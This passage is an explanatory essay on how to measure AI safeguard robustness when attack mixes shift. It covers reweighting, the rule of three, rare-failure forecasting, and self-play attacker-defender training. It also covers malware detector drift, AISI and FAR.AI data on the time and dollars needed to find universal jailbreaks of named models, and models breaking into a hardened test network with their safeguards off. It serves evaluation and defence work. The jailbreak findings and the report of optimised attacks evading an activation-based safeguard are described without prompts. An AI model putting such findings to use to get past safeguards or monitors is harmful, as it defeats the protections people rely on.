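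Suppose a rival defence lets through 10% of the weak attacks and 35% of the strong ones. It does better than the original in the worst case, but on the 95/5 mix it lets through 11.25% of attacks, nearly four times as many as the original. The original remains better until strong attacks make up more than 64% of the total, so even a crude forecast of the mix can be enough to choose between the defences. Choosing by the worst case also involves a forecast, because it amounts to assuming that everyone will use the most effective attack.

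The company can't forecast the mix of attacks with certainty. If it estimates an 80% chance that strong attacks stay at 5% and a 20% chance that they reach 50%, their expected share is 14% and the expected loss is 6.5%, more than twice the loss at the most likely mix.

The company's own logs are the obvious source for the current mix of attacks, but they omit attacks that nobody noticed. If staff detect 90% of weak attacks and 30% of strong ones, a logged mix of 95% weak and 5% strong corresponds to a true mix of about 86% weak and 14% strong, and the loss is 6.3% instead of 2.95%.

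### Reweighting old results

When the mix changes, a tester doesn't have to repeat the whole test. Each old result can count for more or less according to how common that kind of attack has become:

$$\hat{L}(q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{q(a_i)}{p(a_i)}\, \ell_i$$

Here p is an attack type's share in the test, q is its share in the new mix, and ℓ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the mix changes from 95% weak and 5% strong attacks to 50% of each, each weak attack in the test counts as 0.53 attacks and each strong one as 10.

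Large weights make the estimate noisy. A test of 1,000 attacks in the 95/5 mix contains only 50 strong ones, and reweighting its results to a 50/50 mix gives a loss estimate with a standard error of 3.5 points. With 500 attacks of each type, the standard error is 1.1 points. The even split is also slightly more precise for the current 95/5 mix, with a standard error of 0.44 points against 0.46. Testers should therefore run rare, dangerous attacks far more often than they occur.

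Reweighting fails on attacks that were not in the test, because their p is zero and the weight is undefined. The old results contain no information about them. If a new type makes up 10% of the mix and the other types keep their old proportions, the loss could be anywhere from 2.7% to 12.7%.

The method also assumes that every type keeps its success rate. This assumption failed for one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards, which reads the model's internal activity to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. On ordinary prompts, it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 93% of the time. But it blocked none of the optimised attacks, because the optimisation moved their scores into the range of harmless prompts. No reweighting of ordinary harmful prompts would have predicted that. The false alarm rate can also change. Alotaibi and Ahmed set several safeguards to block 1% of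 one collection of harmless prompts, and that rate did not carry over to other collections.

### How far a shift can raise the loss

A tester who can't say what the new mix will be may still be willing to limit how different it is. The usual measure is the total variation distance,

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_k - p_k|$$

which is the share of attacks that would have to change type to turn one mix into the other. Between 95/5 and 50/50 it is 0.45. The types that gain share gain δ in total, and the types that lose share lose δ in total, so

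$$L(q) - L(p) = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\, r_k \;\le\; \delta\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min}) \;\le\; \delta$$

In the example, the tighter limit is 0.45 × 39 = 17.55 points, exactly the rise that occurred, while the looser limit is 45 points. The looser limit also covers attacks nobody has seen, since no attack can succeed more than 100% of the time.

For a good defence, the limit can be far above the measured loss. If the measured loss is 0.1% and 5% of the attacks might change, the loss could reach 5.1%, about fifty times the measured value. The distance δ depends on how finely the tester sorts attacks. If every exact prompt counts as its own type, nearly all of next month's prompts are new and δ is close to 1. Broad types give a smaller δ, but then the tester has to assume that success rates within each type stay the same.

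### When no attack has succeeded

Many safety tests end without a single successful attack. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, if a tester tries 300 attacks and all of them fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%.

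That limit applies to the average over the mix the attacks came from. Suppose a new kind of attack succeeds 40% of the time but made up only 0.2% of the mix at the time of the test. The chance of seeing no success from it in 300 trials is 79%. If that kind of attack later grows to 10% of the mix, the loss is at least 4%, which is four times the upper limit that was correct for the old mix.

Adding δ, the allowance for a shift in the mix, makes the limit valid again at 3/n + δ. With n = 300 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 11%. Running 30,000 trials lowers it only to about 10%, because the extra trials all come from the old mix. Past a certain point, money is better spent on finding out what attackers are doing now than on more trials.

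### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Even with a stable mix of attacks, the rule of three requires about three billion clean trials to show that fewer than one query in a billion causes a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from a few hundred queries by looking at how close each query came to causing a failure.

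A model's answers are partly random, so a prompt that it refuses today may work on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. Let Q(n) be the value that only one prompt in n exceeds. They found that for the most dangerous prompts it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\, n^{-k}$$

where a fit to the ten highest values in the test determines C and k. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these are −6 and −4, so the exponent shrinks by a third for every tenfold increase in n. The forecast for one prompt in 10,000 is then −2.7, or about 0.2%, and for one in 100,000 it is −1.8, or about 1.7%.

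To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results on separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most dangerous prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

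The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. But the average error in the probability itself was under 0.02, so these large misses must mostly concern prompts that almost never work.

Most of these checks used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic check, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers to 10,000 prompts and looked for a telltale keyword. The method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any prompt would work more than half the time. That accuracy is useful to a developer deciding whether to delay a release, but it is not enough to settle the decision.

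The forecasts assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when these assumptions fail. A shift in the distribution can change the risk from the most dangerous prompt far more than it changes the average loss. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 now comes from a skilled attacker whose prompts work half the time. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions is 0.0001, so the average loss rises by at most 0.01 points. But 100,000 prompts now include about ten from that attacker, so the most dangerous of the 100,000 works 50% of the time instead of the forecast 1.7%.

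### Attackers who respond

The changes in the mix discussed so far were unrelated to the defence. Attackers also change methods in response to the defence, which makes a forecast from last month's logs wrong in a predictable direction.

Suppose a weak attack on a company's system costs $0.10 to try and succeeds 1% of the time, while a strong one costs $20 and succeeds 40% of the time. Each success then costs $10 with the weak attack and $50 with the strong one, so 95% of attacks are weak. The company then improves its defence until weak attacks succeed only 0.1% of the time. If it assumes the mix of attacks will stay the same, it will forecast that the share of attacks that succeed will fall from 2.95% to 2.1%. But each success with the weak attack now costs $100, so attackers who notice will switch to the strong one. If they all switch, 40% of attacks will succeed.

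The improvement was still worthwhile. Each success now costs an attacker $50 instead of $10, so a fixed budget buys a fifth as many. When attackers respond, the loss per attack can therefore move in the opposite direction to the harm, so a company should also track the number of successes and what each one costs the attacker.

*Adversarial Classification* (Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats this situation as a game between a spammer and the designer of a spam filter. The spammer looks for the easiest changes that will get a message past the filter. The designer works out those changes in advance and builds a filter for the altered messages. In the paper's experiments, this filter did much better than an ordinary one. But the designer has to know which changes the spammer can make and how hard each one is, and a spammer who learns about the new filter can respond again.

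Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, let the responses continue. One language model plays both attacker and defender, and a separate model scores each exchange. The attacker tries to make the score r as low as possible and the defender tries to raise it:

$$\min_{\text{attacker}}\; \max_{\text{defender}}\; \mathbb{E}[r]$$

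A plain refusal scores zero. At an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, no prompt can produce a negative score, because the defender would do better by refusing. This guarantee covers only safety as judged by the scoring model, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. A model that refuses everything would also meet the guarantee, so they include harmless prompts and penalise refusing them.

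In their comparison, an attacker trained against a fixed defender settled into a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns. When the defender adapted too, the attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning. A list of attacks collected against one version of a system may therefore be of little use for predicting what people will try against the next.

### Malware detectors tested in date order

The best evidence on how quickly a defence loses effectiveness comes from programs that detect malicious Android apps. Researchers had usually tested these detectors on a random sample held back from apps of all dates, so a detector could learn from a malicious app of 2016 and then be tested on one from 2014. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and trained detectors only on the apps from 2014.

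The scores below are F₁ scores, which combine recall (the share of malicious apps caught) with precision (the share of alarms that are correct). The maximum is 1.

| Detector | Shuffled dates | Trained on later apps, tested on earlier | Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

In the realistic test, DREBIN loses more than a third of its score and MaMaDroid more than half. Malware authors getting cleverer can explain only part of this drop, because scores also fall when the test apps are older than the training apps, and nobody could have adapted those older apps to a detector that didn't exist yet. By that comparison, nearly half of DREBIN's drop and two thirds of MaMaDroid's come from separating the dates, though this estimate is rough because the two splits use different training apps. Shuffling probably inflates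 scores mainly by putting close relatives of the test malware in the training set.

To compare detectors over a period, Pendlebury and colleagues average the score f over N monthly tests, giving the first and last months half weight:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \frac{f_k + f_{k+1}}{2}$$

A third detector, based on deep learning, scored about the same as DREBIN on shuffled apps. It scored higher over the 24 months, at 0.64 to DREBIN's 0.58, although DREBIN did better in the first few months. A company that retrains every quarter might therefore sensibly choose DREBIN, while one that never retrains should choose the deep learning detector.

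The same experiments show how much the mix alone can affect a score. A version of DREBIN trained mostly on malware scored 0.45 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.94 when 90% were. It caught the same share of malicious apps in both tests, but the second test had fewer harmless apps and so produced fewer false alarms. The 0.94 is therefore not a fixed property of the detector, which would score much lower on a real app store, where most apps are harmless.

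The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. It lets testers report robustness for a stated window, such as the next three months, which is also good practice when testing AI safeguards.

### What it costs to break a system

If attackers use whichever attack needs the fewest resources to succeed, the amount of resources that attack needs is a natural measure of a defence. This measure also doesn't require a forecast of the mix of attacks.

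The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how hard a system is to break by the working time experts need to break it. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in two leading systems released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, they took 10 minutes to break the earlier system and over 7 hours to break the later one, about 40 times as long. However, for the earlier system the testers found and used a weakness that was already public, while for the later one they had to invent an attack. If nobody had published the first weakness, the gap might have been much smaller. Each time also comes from a single search, and luck greatly affects how long a search takes.

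The improvement was also confined to some systems and subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly more robust. In AISI's data, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, so a developer can't count on the next model being safer just because it is more capable.

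Robustness results can be out of date before customers use the system. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version, so the six-hour figure applies only to the earlier configuration.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures robustness by how many dollars it costs to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every subject tested, and $24 was enough for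 cyber attacks alone. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

These prices assume a low-effort attacker with that particular toolkit. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier attempts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A search that finds nothing gives only a lower bound on the price. If successes come at a constant rate per dollar, the rule of three applies to dollars spent, and $30,000 spent without success supports an average price of at least $10,000.

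The mix of attacks each company faces depends partly on how much it costs to break other companies' models. While Grok costs $58 to break, an attacker who only wants an answer has little reason to spend thousands on Claude. If xAI fixed Grok, some of those attackers would switch to other models, including Claude, and the mix of attacks Anthropic faces would change even if Anthropic did nothing.

### Attackers get better tools

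An estimate of effort also goes out of date because attackers can use newer AI models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of hacking task that models complete 80% of the time, as METR does for software. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, but by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even that trend. The research firm Lyptus separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

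AISI's recent figures are imprecise because only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview passed all six every time. Leaving out any one earlier model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend doesn't depend on a single result.

Suppose the time needed to break a safeguard halved as often as the length of hacking tasks doubled. After t months an initial effort E₀ would be

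$$E(t) = E_0 \times 2^{-t/D}$$

With D at 4.7 months, the 7 hours in AISI's test would shrink to about 1.2 hours after a year, and the 40-fold gain would be gone in about two years. With D at 8 months, the gain would last about three and a half years. These figures illustrate how quickly the gain could vanish if safeguards stayed the same. Developers keep improving them, though, and nobody has shown that jailbreaking gets easier at the same rate as hacking.

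The evidence is more direct for attacks on computer networks. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. By the exact version of the rule of three, its true success rate on this network is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time, so a tester who had used only Sol would have called the network secure.

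Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost per success of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a drop of about 60%. It also reports that AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, no human defenders were watching, one of Windows's main protections was disabled, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't show that a model could get past an alert security team. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the two models can do.

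The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, Engadget reports.

### Worst case or forecast

The two kinds of measure are closer than they look. Suppose a company trusts its forecast p only to within a distance δ and asks for the highest loss that any mix in that range could cause. With the two attack types from the start, the answer is

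$$L_\delta = 2.95\% + 39\% \times \delta$$

until all the weak attacks have become strong ones. At δ = 0 this is the plain forecast. At δ = 0.95 it is 40%, the worst-case score. The dispute is then about how far the mix could move before the company can react, which is partly a question of fact.

For fraud, spam and similar losses, the forecast is usually a better guide than a worst-case score. Each successful attack does limited harm, and the company sees many of them and can change its defenses the next month. Relying on a worst-case score would lead it to spend heavily on defending against attacks that hardly anyone uses.

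When a developer is deciding whether to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the right measure is the worst case within a realistic attack budget, even though it exaggerates the typical loss, because one success may be one too many. The expected harm is a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss, and the probability is hard to estimate because it depends on the rare, skilled attackers whom logs and samples miss. A universal jailbreak makes forecasting even harder because it can be very hard to find but trivial to copy. Its share of the mix may go from zero to most of the serious attacks within days of someone posting it online.

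How long a result stays usable depends on what the tester found. A successful attack remains proof of a weakness until somebody changes the defence. A failure to break the system loses value even if the defence stays the same, because attackers improve. The company can calculate when a forecast of expected loss will stop being usable. If it tolerates a loss of 10% and the mix moves by at most 3 percentage points a month, the forecast of 2.95% stays usable for about six months. If the attacks entering the mix might be unknown ones that always succeed, it stays usable for a little over two months.

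Those dates depend on a guess about how fast the mix moves, and only repeated testing with dated attacks can replace the guess. A tester would save the attack tools and the defence from each period and run every combination:

| | March defence | October defence |
|---|---|---|
| March attacks | 10% | 2% |
| October attacks | 30% | 12% |

In this invented example, both the defence and the attackers improved a great deal between March and October, but someone who compared the two months directly would see only a change from 10% to 12% and conclude that little had happened. Franco's comparison of Claude releases lacks one of these four results. The tester should also sample real attacks in each period to estimate the mix, and can use the cumulative sum method between tests to detect a change in the success rate.

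Companies could then publish a quarterly forecast of the mix of attacks and, three months later, check whether it was more accurate than assuming no change. If the forecasts are more accurate and actual losses stay within the stated limits, there is a good case for using them to set budgets and choose defences. If most of the harm keeps coming from attacks the forecasts didn't include, the defenders of worst-case testing are right, and better statistics on known attacks won't help.
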